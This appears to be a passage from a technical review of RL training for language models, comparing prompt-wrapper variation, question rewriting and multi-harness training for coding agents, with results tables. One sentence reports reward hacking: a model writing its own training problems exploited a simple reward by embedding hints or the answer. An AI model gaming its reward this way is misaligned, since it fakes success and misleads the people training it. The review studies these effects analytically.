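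The puzzle average was also lower after training on all three domains (49.73%) than after training on puzzles alone (61.98%). Li and colleagues take this as a sign that puzzles require specialisation, but the difference may be due to less training on puzzles. The settings for puzzle training specify 25 passes through the data, while every mixture that included mathematics used the mathematics settings, which specify 12.

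The total amount of training also differed. The three domains together have about 39,800 problems, so 12 passes would give the model about 478,000 problems, counting repeats, compared with 195,000 for 25 passes through the 7,800 puzzles. The model trained on all three domains could therefore have had more practice overall but less on each puzzle. Both differences would help explain its scores even if variety had no effect.

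### Separating formats from skills

In these experiments, new task types usually brought new skills along with new formats. A model may do better after training on 256 environments because it no longer depends on one format, because it has learned more skills, or for both reasons. Telling these explanations apart would require experiments that vary skills and formats separately.

| | One format | Many formats |
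|---|---|---|
| One skill | Logic grids, always as a list of clues with a table for the answer | The same logic grids as seating plans, timetables, equations and so on |
| Many skills | Logic, arithmetic, sorting and other problems, all as a list of facts with a table for the answer | Each kind of problem in its own format |

Zeng and colleagues compared training on one skill in one format (top left of the table) with training on many skills in many formats (bottom right). The important condition to add is one skill in many formats (top right). Suppose a model scores 40% on an unrelated task before training, 34% after training on one skill in one format, and 46% after training on many skills in many formats. If training on one skill in many formats also gave about 46%, the variety of formats would explain the difference, but if it gave 34%, the variety of skills would explain it. Training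 on many skills in one format (bottom left) would show whether a shared format hurts performance even when the model practises many skills.

For the top row, a program could generate 10,000 logic grids and write each one in every format. One model would train on all the grids in a single format, and another would train on each grid in a randomly chosen format. Both would see the grids in the same order, with the same number of steps and rollouts and an equally strict checker. The prompt wrapper would also stay the same, because varying it would mix two kinds of template. The researchers would test both models and the untrained one on new grids in familiar formats, on new grids in formats that neither model had trained on, and on other tasks such as Countdown and programming.

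The formats would need to be chosen carefully, because a puzzle may be easier as a timetable than as a set of equations, and the discussion of difficulty above suggests that this alone could change the result. One solution is to use only formats in which the untrained model does about equally well. Another is to train several models, each on a different single format, and compare their average performance with that of a model trained on all the formats. Averaging would also keep the single-format result from depending on one unusually good or bad format. Each configuration would need several runs with different random seeds.

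Running the experiment with 1, 4, 16 and 64 formats would also test Lu and colleagues' averaging argument. If the template-specific parts of the updates are independent, each fourfold increase in formats should halve the size of their average. Going from 1 format to 4 should therefore help more than going from 4 to 16, and going from 16 to 64 should make little difference. If performance improved only beyond 16 formats, averaging would be a poor explanation.

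## Experiments that vary the wording around the same problems

Some researchers keep the training problems the same and change only their presentation, which comes close to training one skill in many formats. Lu and colleagues vary the prompt wrapper. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) varies the wording of the question. Both methods improved mathematics scores, but neither group set out to measure whether training in a single format harms performance on other tasks.

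### One wrapper for each group of rollouts

Lu and colleagues call their method PrAg-PO, short for prompt augmented policy optimization. It works as follows:

1. Draw a problem from the training set.
2. Draw a wrapper at random from a pool of 13, or 35 for one of the models.
3. Sample eight rollouts for the problem in that wrapper.
4. Score each rollout 0 or 1 for correctness, and between 0 and 1 for following that wrapper's format.
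5. Compute the advantages within this group of eight.
6. Combine 32 such groups into one update.

The method averages out the template-specific parts of the gradient by mixing wrappers within each update. With 32 groups and 13 wrappers, an update includes 12 of the wrappers on average.

Some of the 13 wrappers ask for step-by-step reasoning, and others begin the model's answer with a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". Several require tags like DeepSeek's, and two require a separate section in which the model checks its solution. Lu and colleagues dropped those two for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, whose reasoning already included so much second-guessing that these wrappers slightly lowered its accuracy. A language model wrote 23 of the 35 wrappers in the DeepSeek model's pool.

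In a typical tagged wrapper, the format score is computed by counting strings, and each of four tags adds 0.25 if it appears exactly once. Suppose three rollouts are correct and have all four tags, one is correct but has only two, and four are wrong but have all four. Adding the format score to a correctness score of 1 or 0 gives totals of 2, 1.5 and 1, and advantages of +1.21, +0.13 and −0.94. The correct answer with missing tags gets almost no credit. A wrapper with no format requirement gives every rollout a format score of 1, which cancels out, so the same answers would have advantages of +1 if correct and −1 if wrong.

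The example also shows why all eight rollouts need the same wrapper. In a mixed group, a rollout whose wrapper required no tags would automatically get full marks for format, giving it an unfair lead over the others.

### Better mathematics and a later collapse

The training set was 8,523 medium and hard problems from MATH. For comparison, Lu and colleagues trained the same models with GRPO and with DAPO's changes to the update rule, using one wrapper per run. They tested every model on mathematics in its default wrapper.

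| Model | Before training | GRPO | DAPO | PrAg-PO | Step of PrAg-PO checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.4 | 48.4 | 49.6 | 51.8 | 2,480 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 62.3 | 1,160 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.9 | 54.1 | 60.7 | 62.0 | 720 |

*Share of all test questions answered correctly, in percent, at the best checkpoint.*

The single-wrapper runs collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps, while PrAg-PO kept improving past 2,000. But two of the three best checkpoints in the table come from well before step 2,000, so unusually long training does not explain those two models' lead.

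For Qwen2.5-Math, the lead over DAPO is about 34 of 1,560 questions. If each benchmark counts equally, the lead almost disappears, with 44.15% for the checkpoint in the table and 44.12% for DAPO. A later checkpoint, from step 2,720, beats DAPO by both averages, but only by 1.1 and 1.3 points. Lu and colleagues chose all these checkpoints by their test scores, and a run that takes longer to collapse has more good checkpoints to choose from. The variation they report comes only from repeating the test five times on the same trained model, and scores could vary more between training runs.

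Repetition may have contributed to the collapses. If each step covers one batch of 128 problems, as is usual, step 1,500 comes after about 23 passes through the data and step 2,480 after about 37. Over 37 passes, a model trained with one wrapper would receive each prompt 37 times, while a model trained with 13 would receive each combination of problem and wrapper about three times. Less repetition could delay memorisation even if the model never came to depend on a wrapper.

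### Why the wrappers needed their own rewards

When Lu and colleagues kept the 13 prompt wrappers but rewarded only correct answers, the model mostly did not follow the instructions and wrote free-form solutions. Accuracy was lower throughout, and training collapsed at about step 1,500, so varying the prompt was not enough to keep training stable.

They conclude that the model has to practise different formats of reasoning. But a format reward also changes what GRPO can learn from. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and only some have the right tags, GRPO still updates the model. Training with a single tagged wrapper and its format reward would separate the benefit of the extra reward from that of variety.

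One format rule, meant to stop the model from adding gibberish, gave no format credit to rollouts with more than 70 characters after the boxed answer. The rule caused an early collapse and substantially lowered accuracy, so a collapse can depend on the details of one format rule as well as on the number of wrappers.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether one especially good wrapper was responsible for the gains. They evaluated the Qwen2.5-Math model in different wrappers during training and found similar accuracy in all of them. This suggests that the trained model does not depend on a particular wrapper, but training with any one of them alone might have worked as well. More importantly for template overfitting, the comparison does not include models trained on a single wrapper. If such models scored much lower in unfamiliar wrappers after training but not before, that would be direct evidence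 that a fixed wrapper makes a model dependent on it.

The collapses usually came with sharp jumps in entropy. PrAg-PO's entropy changed more smoothly than DAPO's and its large swings began later, though it was not consistently higher. PrAg-PO delayed the collapse, but a model could still collapse if training went on long enough.

These results are good evidence that varied wrappers with matching rewards can help a small model learn more mathematics from a fixed set of problems. The experiments did not test programming, puzzles or any other domain, so they cannot show whether the method would prevent a loss like the one on Countdown.

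Wrappers can also make hard problems easier. *P²O* (2026) searches for prompt templates that help a model with problems it usually fails. The researchers stopped training after one pass and tried the templates on 1,980 hard problems. In 202 groups where every rollout had failed, at least one rollout now succeeded, so GRPO could learn from those groups again. Some of them would probably have contained a correct answer on a second try even without the templates. Still, the result suggests that varied wrappers might also help by occasionally making such problems usable for training.

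### Rewriting the question and pooling the answers

It is unclear whether ordinary training makes language models depend on a question's wording. *Beyond Compression* (2026) gave models three paraphrases of each problem and 16 attempts at each paraphrase. Of the problems a model solved in at least one wording, the researchers measured the share it failed in at least one other. For Qwen3-4B, this share fell from 51% in the base model to 6% in the finished one. For a DeepSeek mathematics model, it was 54% after supervised training and 56% after GRPO, so reinforcement learning made little difference.

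Like Yao and colleagues' strict score, this measure partly reflects general ability. If a model's chance of solving each paraphrase within 16 attempts were independent of the others and rose from 50% to 95%, the share would fall from 86% to 14%. Qwen3's improvement therefore does not prove that it became less sensitive to wording, but these results show no sign that training made it more sensitive.

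Le and colleagues rewrote questions for a different reason. They wanted GRPO to learn from problems that are too easy or too hard, and to keep the model from settling on one way of solving each problem. Their method, TA-GRPO, uses GPT-4-Turbo to write three new versions of every question. In their example, the original question is how much Tim must invest at 7% a year, compounded quarterly, to have $60,000 after five years. A rewrite describes a deposit that grows by 1.75% in each of 20 quarters. The model solves the original with the standard interest formula and the rewrite with a discount factor.

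The model writes eight answers to each of the four versions. TA-GRPO then computes the advantages over all 32 answers together, whereas PrAg-PO compares only answers to the same prompt. For example, the model might get the original wording right in none of its eight attempts, and the three rewrites right in none, two and six.

| Version | Correct answers | Separate groups: correct / wrong | Pooled: correct / wrong |
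|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 of 8 | – / 0 | – / −0.58 |
| First rewrite | 0 of 8 | – / 0 | – / −0.58 |
| Second rewrite | 2 of 8 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| Third rewrite | 6 of 8 | +0.58 / −1.73 | +1.73 / −0.58 |

*Advantages in an invented example.*

The model would learn nothing from the first two versions if each version had its own group, but pooling lets all 32 answers affect the update. TA-GRPO also treats every answer as if the model had written it for the original question, so the update makes successful solutions to the easier wordings more probable when the model is given the harder one.

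Pooling may have a drawback, since it can reward the model for a turn of phrase that merely goes with an easy wording. If all eight answers to one version share a turn of phrase, the rewards and penalties for it cancel out when those answers form a separate group, but not when they are pooled with answers to harder versions.

The method treats all the answers alike on the grounds that the model responds to a rewrite much as it does to the original. Le and colleagues' proof that the updates remain stable also depends on this similarity. But the method is useful only to the extent that the rewrites lead to different solutions and success rates, so they have to change the model's answers slightly.

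The TA-GRPO paper also proves an upper bound on the gap between training and test success. The bound is infinite for a model trained on one wording and tested on others, though this does not mean the gap is large. For TA-GRPO, the bound is finite only if every test question could also have occurred in training, so it is infinite for a science test after training on mathematics.

### Gains outside the training set

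Le and colleagues trained four models on 7,498 MATH problems. They counted Minerva and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, as out-of-domain tests. The scores are pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 answers is correct.

| Model | Minerva, before | Minerva, GRPO | Minerva, TA-GRPO | GPQA, before | GPQA, GRPO | GPQA, TA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 49.64 | 51.34 | 53.07 | 61.10 | 66.91 | 76.52 |
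| Qwen3-4B-Base | 57.19 | 58.25 | 60.81 | 77.84 | 78.96 | 84.85 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 25.98 | 29.26 | 30.98 | 50.49 | 52.68 | 59.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 42.30 | 44.49 | 46.82 | 60.57 | 63.75 | 68.74 |

*Pass@32, in percent.*

Ordinary GRPO improved every score in the table, so there was no drop in scores for the rewrites to prevent. TA-GRPO added about two points on Minerva and five to ten on GPQA-Diamond.

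The larger gain, on GPQA-Diamond, is harder to interpret because that test normally gives four options per question. With 32 random guesses, someone would almost always hit the right one, for a pass@32 of 99.99%, which is higher than any model's score. A model can therefore improve its pass@32 just by varying its final answers more. The Minerva gains are better evidence of transfer because guessing is much less likely to succeed there, but part of that test is mathematics. Single-attempt accuracy would be more informative for both tests, and Le and colleagues' curves show smaller gains with fewer attempts.

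They offer more evidence that rewriting works as intended. Before training, the share of questions whose answers all received the same reward was 18.6% lower with rewrites for the smaller Qwen model and 13.8% lower for the larger one. But the groups with rewrites had 32 answers and those without had eight, and a larger group is less likely to receive the same reward for every answer even without rewriting. If a model has a 5% chance of success, all eight attempts fail 66% of the time and all 32 fail 19% of the time.

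In a fairer comparison, where GRPO and DAPO used 32 answers to the original question, TA-GRPO still did better. On AIME 2024 and 2025, it led by 3.5 and 1.4 points with the smaller Qwen model and by 6.9 and 2.1 with the larger one. Each competition has 30 problems, so these leads range from less than half a problem to about two.

In another test, Le and colleagues kept the rewrites but dropped the pooling and the link to the original question. This version kept roughly half of TA-GRPO's full gain over DAPO, which was 4.97 points for the smaller Qwen model and 4.35 for the larger. The DAPO run sampled a quarter as many answers as TA-GRPO, so the half they credit to rewriting may include some benefit from sampling more answers.

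### Harder questions and different kinds of answer

Other methods change more than the wording. In *Beyond Pass@1* (2025), the model being trained writes new problems based on its own correct solutions, and each new problem is supposed to have the same answer as the original. The researchers found that the model could exploit a simple reward for writing these problems by including strong hints, or even the answer, in them.

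Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Is Better*, instead used OpenAI's o3 to make MATH problems harder without changing their answers. In one problem, Emily and Berengere want to buy a cake that costs 6 euros. Emily has a five-dollar bill, a euro is worth $1.25, and the question is how much Berengere must add. The first kind of rewrite adds a long story about a Paris pastry shop. The second defines a new term, the "euro-gap", and asks for its value. The third requires the solver to work out the exchange rate by finding two positive integers whose sum is 9 and whose squares add up to 41, then dividing the larger by the smaller. The integers are 5 and 4, so the rate is still 1.25 and the answer is still 2 euros.

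| Training data | Average score | Accuracy on the rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 39.90 | 79.77 (originals) |
| With plain rephrasings | 40.73 | – |
| With stories | 40.95 | 77.31 |
| With new terms | 41.24 | 76.87 |
| With extra problems | 41.53 | 72.04 |
| With all three kinds | 42.17 | – |

*The average covers six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The last column shows how well the instruct version of that model did on each kind of question. All figures are percentages.*

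The total amount of training was the same in each row, so extra practice does not explain the gains. But harder kinds of rewrite helped more, so it is difficult to separate the effect of varied wording from that of difficulty. Plain rephrasing comes closest to changing the wording alone, and it added only 0.8 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote those rephrasings, which may have limited their benefit, although harder rewrites by a 7-billion-parameter model still added 1.2 points.

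In *Cog-DRIFT*, Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026) vary how much help the model gets with the answer. They collected 958 problems that a Qwen model had failed 64 times in a row. Each problem first appears with four possible answers, then with ten, then with part of the answer filled in, and finally with no help. A problem moves to the next stage when the model gets at least half of its attempts right. The model must always write out the full answer, so it cannot just learn to pick a letter.

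This study did find harm from ordinary training. GRPO on the unaided problems cut the Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 from 46.92% to 31.87%. A Llama model's score on a test of reasoning about dates dropped from 54.87% to 38.85%. With the new method, these scores were 51.74% and 62.82%. But models learn very little from GRPO on problems they almost never solve, as with Li and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward, so the method may have helped by making the problems solvable rather than by varying their format.

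A separate experiment used supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions. The score on a hard mathematics test was 15.67% before training, 14.82% after training with four options, 16.15% with partly filled answers, and 18.36% with both. Chen, Prasad and colleagues conclude that a variety of formats is crucial. But the choice of formats evidently mattered more than their number, because combining unaided problems with either of the other formats gave scores of 12.39% and 12.61%, lower than with no training.

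### Cost and the risk of changing the answer

PrAg-PO and TA-GRPO vary different kinds of template and have different costs.

| | PrAg-PO | TA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Prompt wrapper and format of the reasoning | Wording of the problem |
| What stays fixed | The problem's wording and the boxed answer | The prompt wrapper and the boxed answer |
| Answers per problem | 8 | 32 |
| Main extra cost | Writing wrappers and format checks | Rewriting the questions and sampling four times as many answers |
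| Risk of changing the answer | Very low | Depends on the quality of the rewrites |

Rewriting problems is cheap. Dai and colleagues paid about $184 for 22,500 rewrites, almost exactly as many as TA-GRPO needs for its training set. The extra sampling is more expensive. On two A100 processors, Le and colleagues took about 24 hours to train the smaller Qwen model with TA-GRPO and six with GRPO. However, TA-GRPO matched the pass@32 of GRPO and DAPO models trained on up to 2.5 times as many problems, so the extra training time may be worthwhile where good problems are scarce.

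Rewriting a problem can easily alter one of its conditions, whereas a wrapper leaves the problem unchanged. In one example from TA-GRPO's instructions to GPT-4-Turbo, the original question requires four constants to be non-zero, but the rewrite requires this of "all variables", which would include x. The answer happens to stay the same. Dai and colleagues had o3 compare 100 rewrites of each kind with the originals, and it judged 97–99% of them equivalent. Since o3 had also written the rewrites, it may have missed some of its own mistakes.

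The damage from a bad rewrite depends on how the method groups answers. Dai and colleagues compare only answers to the same version of a problem. They argue that a faulty version is harmless because all its answers will be marked wrong and produce no update. This is usually right, but a model might overlook the altered condition and give the original answer, which would be marked correct. If one of eight rollouts did this, it would get an advantage of +2.65 for misreading the question.

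In a pooled group, a faulty rewrite affects training unless every other answer is wrong too. Suppose the model solves each of three versions in six of eight attempts, and a mistake in the fourth version makes all eight of its answers count as wrong. Each of those eight answers gets an advantage of −1.13, even if it solves the altered problem correctly. The harm is limited because TA-GRPO applies the update to the original question, for which these answers really are wrong, but the update also penalizes any sound reasoning in them.

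This risk can be avoided for puzzles that come from a generator, because the program that creates a puzzle can also write it in several formats without a language model rephrasing it. Changing the format does not change the structure of a logic grid, and light rephrasing like TA-GRPO's would probably leave most of that structure in place. If the structure caused the fall in performance on Countdown, neither method would be likely to prevent it.

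## Coding and tool-using agents trained in one harness

A harness keeps far more of the format constant than a prompt wrapper does, because a wrapper surrounds only one question, while an agent that repairs software may exchange a hundred messages with its harness, all following the same conventions. A model that always trains in one harness may learn those conventions along with how to solve the task. In 2026, several groups tested how well such agents perform when the conventions change.

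### What stays the same in every episode

The most visible convention is the syntax of tool calls. Suppose an agent wants to save a two-line program to a file. One harness might require the call in JSON, a common data format:

```
{"name": "write_file", "arguments": {"path": "leap.py",
 "text": "if year % 4 == 0:\n    print(\"leap\")"}}
```

Another might require tags in the style of XML:

```
<write_file>
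<path>leap.py</path>
<text>
if year % 4 == 0:
    print("leap")
</text>
</write_file>
```

Both calls save the same program, but in JSON the agent has to write the line break as \n and put a backslash before each inner quotation mark. A model trained to make calls only in the other syntax could easily omit a backslash, and the call would fail even though the program was right.

The harness also determines how much the model can see of its earlier work. Some harnesses keep the complete record, while others replace all but the last few turns with a summary. An agent with the complete record can look up an error message from 30 turns ago, but an agent working from summaries has to write down whatever it will need later before a summary replaces those turns.

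Finally, the harness controls the order of work. It may require a plan before the first action, issue a reminder to check progress every three steps, or leave these decisions to the model. A model that always gets a reminder to check its work gains little extra reward from learning to check it unprompted.

Rewards can tie a model more closely to one syntax. GRPO alone does little to reinforce tokens that all the rollouts in a group share, but developers often add a separate penalty for malformed calls. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a penalty for a coding model from Alibaba. A program checks the format of every call and penalizes the tokens of invalid ones. This prevents many wasted steps, but whether a call is valid depends on the harness.

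### What developers report about released models

The clearest description of harness overfitting comes from the Chinese company Kuaishou. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, distinguish three kinds:

- Format overfitting: the model makes more calls that the harness cannot read once the syntax changes.
- Context-structure overfitting: the model does worse when the harness arranges the history differently.
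- Control-flow overfitting: the model fails to plan for itself in a harness that does not tell it when to reflect or stop.

To prevent this, they trained the model in one simple harness and several complex ones, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source assistant OpenClaw. They do not report how large any of the three effects was, or compare the model with one trained in a single harness, so their account is an assertion, though it comes from people who train such agents. The model's benchmark scores do not show whether the account is correct either, because the main harness in those tests was Claude Code, which the model had trained in.

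The same report gives evidence that bad training runs can result from faults in the environment rather than the model. Huang and colleagues at first attributed crashes and slow progress to their learning algorithm, but then found that about 16% of early rollouts contained a failure of the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent's commands run. Some of these failures reversed the reward, so that a correct repair counted as wrong. After they cut the error rate to below 2%, training collapsed about a tenth as often.

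In a controlled comparison in the Qwen report, Cao and colleagues varied the number of tool-call templates in training while keeping the amount of data and the training settings the same. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, rose with the number of templates. Their full list has 21 templates, with calls in JSON, XML, Python and mixtures of these.

The comparison is good evidence that varied call syntax helps, but it may not apply to reinforcement learning, because the report presents it in a discussion of training data and does not say which kind of training was used. A higher score on SWE-bench Verified also may not mean that the model handles unfamiliar syntax better. If the test used a syntax that only the larger sets contained, part of the increase would come from practice with that syntax.

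Cao and colleagues also tested whether finished models could write correctly formatted calls for five coding tools.

| Model | Lowest of five | Highest of five | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.0 | 84.0 | 49.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 69.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0 | 100.0 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 83.0 | 98.0 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 |

*Correctly formatted calls, in percent.*

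GLM-4.7 solves 74.2% of SWE-bench Verified in the SWE-agent harness, yet it got every call right for one tool and none for another. A capable model can evidently fail completely because of syntax. Qwen3-Coder-Next had a high average, though DeepSeek-V3.2's was slightly higher. The table does not include a version of Qwen3-Coder-Next trained on a single template, so it cannot show that the variety of templates produced that model's high average.

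Working in a harness also takes more than writing valid calls. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved between 70.6% and 71.3% of SWE-bench Verified in three harnesses. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work on the command line, its scores ranged from 25.8% in Qwen Code, made by the same company as the model, to 36.2% in another harness. The model's training data included examples from both of these harnesses.

### One harness against many

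The most thorough comparison is in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026), which divides a harness into five parts: the system prompt, tool interface, presentation of tool output, handling of history, and workflow. Each part has three versions, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. One version of the tool interface, for example, replaces the tools' names with meaningless identifiers and adds tools that do not work.

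The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on office and file tasks, either in one harness or in 18. They chose the 18 so that any two versions of different harness parts appeared together in exactly two harnesses. They then tested the trained models in 18 other combinations of parts and in Claude Code, which is not one of the 243 possible combinations.

| Harnesses in training | 18 new combinations | Claude Code |
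|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 19.31 | 24.47 |
| Plain harness | 31.06 | 28.57 |
| Harness A | 35.79 | 36.11 |
| Harness B | 33.52 | 33.11 |
| Harness C | 35.15 | 32.72 |
| 18 harnesses | 40.86 | 37.22 |

*Average success on three benchmarks, in percent.*

Training in 18 harnesses gave the best result in both tests, with the same number of steps and rollouts. However, its lead in the new combinations partly reflects practice, because the training had included every version of every part. Training only in the plain harness had included no renamed tools or summarised histories.

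Claude Code is therefore the better test of transfer, and there the choice of training harness mattered more than the number of harnesses. The four models trained in one harness differed by up to 7.5 points, while the best of them, trained in harness A, scored only 1.1 points below the model trained in 18. Training in harness A alone gave 91% of the 18-harness model's improvement over the untrained model.

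Harness A is one of the more cluttered ones, with renamed tools, useless extra tools and irrelevant details in the tool output. It keeps only the last three turns in full, and it requires a plan and regular checks. Such a harness may force the model to read tool descriptions and keep track of its work, or it may just resemble Claude Code more than the plain one does. Bai and colleagues chose the four harnesses to differ from one another, without looking at results, so they did not deliberately select an unusually good one. But each score comes from one trained model, which they evaluated three times, and another training run might give a different order.

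Results with a larger, 30-billion-parameter model show more directly that training in one harness can hurt performance in others. On one benchmark, the model trained only in the plain harness scored 59.82% in that harness, and the model trained in 18 harnesses scored 59.63%. In the new combinations, the first model scored 48.12% and the second 58.60%. General ability cannot explain this ten-point difference, because the two models did about equally well in the plain harness. In Claude Code, the difference was 3.6 points.

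### How much variety helps

More harnesses did not always give better results. The next table shows the small model's scores on two of the benchmarks.

| Harnesses in training | ClawGym-Bench, new combinations | ClawGym-Bench, Claude Code | PinchBench, new combinations | PinchBench, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain) | 37.33 | 38.96 | 45.60 | 40.95 |
| 3 | 48.76 | 43.80 | 49.04 | 48.81 |
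| 18, chosen at random | 47.90 | 42.78 | 51.28 | 48.74 |
| 18, balanced | 52.78 | 45.37 | 56.24 | 51.47 |

*Success in percent.*

In Claude Code, most of the improvement came from going from one harness to three, which together contained every version of every part. Training in 18 random harnesses worked about as well as training in those three. Lu and colleagues' averaging argument predicts the same pattern for prompt wrappers, with a large early gain followed by smaller ones. But it does not explain why the balanced set of 18 harnesses beat both the random set of 18 and the full set of 243.

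The model trained in all 243 harnesses did worse than the one trained in 18, even in the test combinations, which it had practised. It may have had too little time in each. Training ran for 300 steps of 16 tasks, or 4,800 groups of rollouts. If these were spread evenly, each harness got about 267 groups in the 18-harness run and about 20 in the 243-harness run. A longer run would show whether the model trained in 243 catches up.

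Bai and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-5.4, rate the agents' behaviour in the new combinations. Training in many harnesses instead of one most improved the agents' ability to keep track of their progress, follow the required workflow and recover from errors. It improved their handling of the tool interface less, and their reading of tool output least. If these ratings are right, the history and the workflow matter at least as much as the syntax of calls, which is the easiest part to notice and vary.

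### What carries over from a single harness

A model trained in one harness usually improves in others too. When tested in Claude Code, all four single-harness runs above scored 4.1 to 11.6 points higher than the untrained model. Bai and colleagues also trained models only in OpenClaw, a complete assistant that people use in practice. This raised the small model's average in Claude Code from 24.47% to 33.38%, and the larger one's from 32.03% to 36.28%.

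In *OpenForge RL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found the same with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and everyday tasks such as reading email or updating a helpdesk ticket. They trained one model only in ZeroClaw, a lightweight relative of OpenClaw, and another in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex.

| Training | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0 (+13.5) | 14.7 (+3.3) | 16.8 (+4.6) |
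| All three | 48.5 (+16.0) | 20.9 (+9.5) | 32.5 (+20.3) |

*Success in one attempt, in percent, with the change from the untrained model.*

The model trained only in ZeroClaw also improved in OpenClaw and Codex, which were new to it. In points, these gains were about a quarter and a third of the gain in ZeroClaw. But relative to the starting scores, the gains were much more similar, at 29% in OpenClaw, 38% in Codex and 42% in ZeroClaw. An agent that succeeds only 12% of the time may fail in a harness for many reasons that practice in another harness cannot fix. In OpenClaw and Codex, for instance, the model had to learn about the benchmark's tools from separate instruction files.

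The much larger gains of +9.5 and +20.3 show how much a developer can gain by training in the harness that users will have. They do not measure transfer, because that model had trained in both harnesses. The second model also scored 2.5 points higher in ZeroClaw itself, although the two models trained on the same tasks. This result is more relevant to overfitting, and Yu and colleagues attribute it to the greater variety of tools and control flows. The second model's scores are identical to those of the paper's main model, which also trained in a fourth, simpler harness, so the comparison may be between one harness and four rather than one and three.

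Before reinforcement learning, both models were trained to imitate successful episodes from a stronger model. In the main model, imitation raised the ZeroClaw score by 12.0 points and reinforcement learning added another 4.0. In Codex, imitation added 8.9 points and reinforcement learning added 11.4. Yu and colleagues do not give this breakdown for the model trained only in ZeroClaw, so its gains in new harnesses could come mostly from imitation.

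Imitation alone does not guarantee transfer between harnesses, though. Before any reinforcement learning, Cao and colleagues trained Qwen models on episodes that a larger model had produced in various harnesses. More episodes from a harness steadily improved performance in that harness, but helped much less in others. Training on SWE-agent episodes helped moderately in OpenHands, a more specialised harness, but training on OpenHands episodes helped little in SWE-agent.

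### A test with very small gains

Training in several harnesses does not always produce a measurable gain in a new one. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to repair software in four harnesses: Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent. They first trained the model to imitate successful repairs, then trained it further on a fixed set of 5,543 recorded episodes. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified in the same four harnesses and in a minimal one held out of training.

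Their main question was whether to compare an episode only with others from the same harness or with episodes from all four. As in TA-GRPO, pooling lets the model learn from problems on which rewards don't differ within each harness. But if every attempt at a problem succeeds in OpenHands and every attempt fails in Aider, the difference in reward may only reflect that OpenHands is easier to use.

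| Harness in the test | After imitation | RL, separate groups | RL, pooled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 1.97 | 1.66 | 2.70 |
| SWE-agent | 4.85 | 5.86 | 5.35 |
| Qwen Code | 7.44 | 6.94 | 7.44 |
| OpenHands | 8.53 | 10.24 | 10.34 |
| New harness | 4.38 | 4.28 | 4.38 |

*Problems solved, in percent.*

Across the four training harnesses, the average gain from reinforcement learning was 0.48 points with separate groups and 0.77 with pooled groups. OpenHands accounted for well over half of each average gain. It also had the highest success rate in training episodes, 27.0% compared with 6.9% for Aider, so the model had more good examples to learn from there.

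In the new harness, the researchers estimated a change of −0.03 points with separate groups and +0.13 with pooled ones, using only problems on which they could grade every attempt. Both 95% confidence intervals include zero. The gains may still have carried over, because the test could reliably detect only differences of about one point and would probably have missed a gain of 0.77 even if all of it had transferred.

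The harness affected scores much more than the training did. The six models in the study solved an average of 2.14% of the problems in Aider and 9.27% in OpenHands, a gap of 7.13 points. This gap is not evidence of overfitting, because the model already solved 2.59% of the problems in Aider and 8.13% in OpenHands before either stage of training. The gap grew from 5.5 points before training to 8.6 after training with separate groups and 7.6 with pooled ones, but each score is based on two attempts per problem and could easily be off by a point.

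Another model, Seed-Coder-8B, produced no repairs in OpenHands or Qwen Code because all 2,000 of its attempts ended in a harness error. The researchers had not trained it in any harness, so a model can fail in an unfamiliar harness even without reinforcement learning in another.

The study includes no model trained in only one harness, so it cannot show whether training in four works better. The model also learned from recorded episodes and solved few problems to begin with. A stronger agent that keeps trying new approaches during training might gain more but also depend more on its harness.

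### Misleading tools and tools that fail

A harness can also change in ways that its designers did not intend. Tool descriptions go out of date, two tools may have the same name, and servers return errors. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, collected 22 such problems from bug reports and earlier research and added them to 199 short tool-use tasks. They sorted the problems into four groups:

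- Changed text: typing errors in the request, or a reworded request or tool description.
- Confusable tools: an additional tool with the same name as the right one or a similar function.
- Misleading details: a name or description that makes the wrong tool look faster or cheaper.
- Runtime errors: the first call returns an error such as a timeout, and the model has to try again.

They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on about 4,000 examples that contained problems from the first three groups. For comparison, they used a public model that other researchers had trained the same way on clean examples, and one trained to imitate clean examples.

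| Training | Clean tasks | Changed text | Confusable tools | Misleading details | Runtime errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 59.4 | 41.3 | 16.2 | 37.1 |
| RL, clean examples | 63.8 | 61.8 | 49.5 | 18.8 | 32.3 |
| RL, altered examples | 64.3 | 63.4 | 49.6 | 31.2 | 41.2 |
| Imitation, clean examples | 59.8 | 57.9 | 41.4 | 15.5 | 2.1 |

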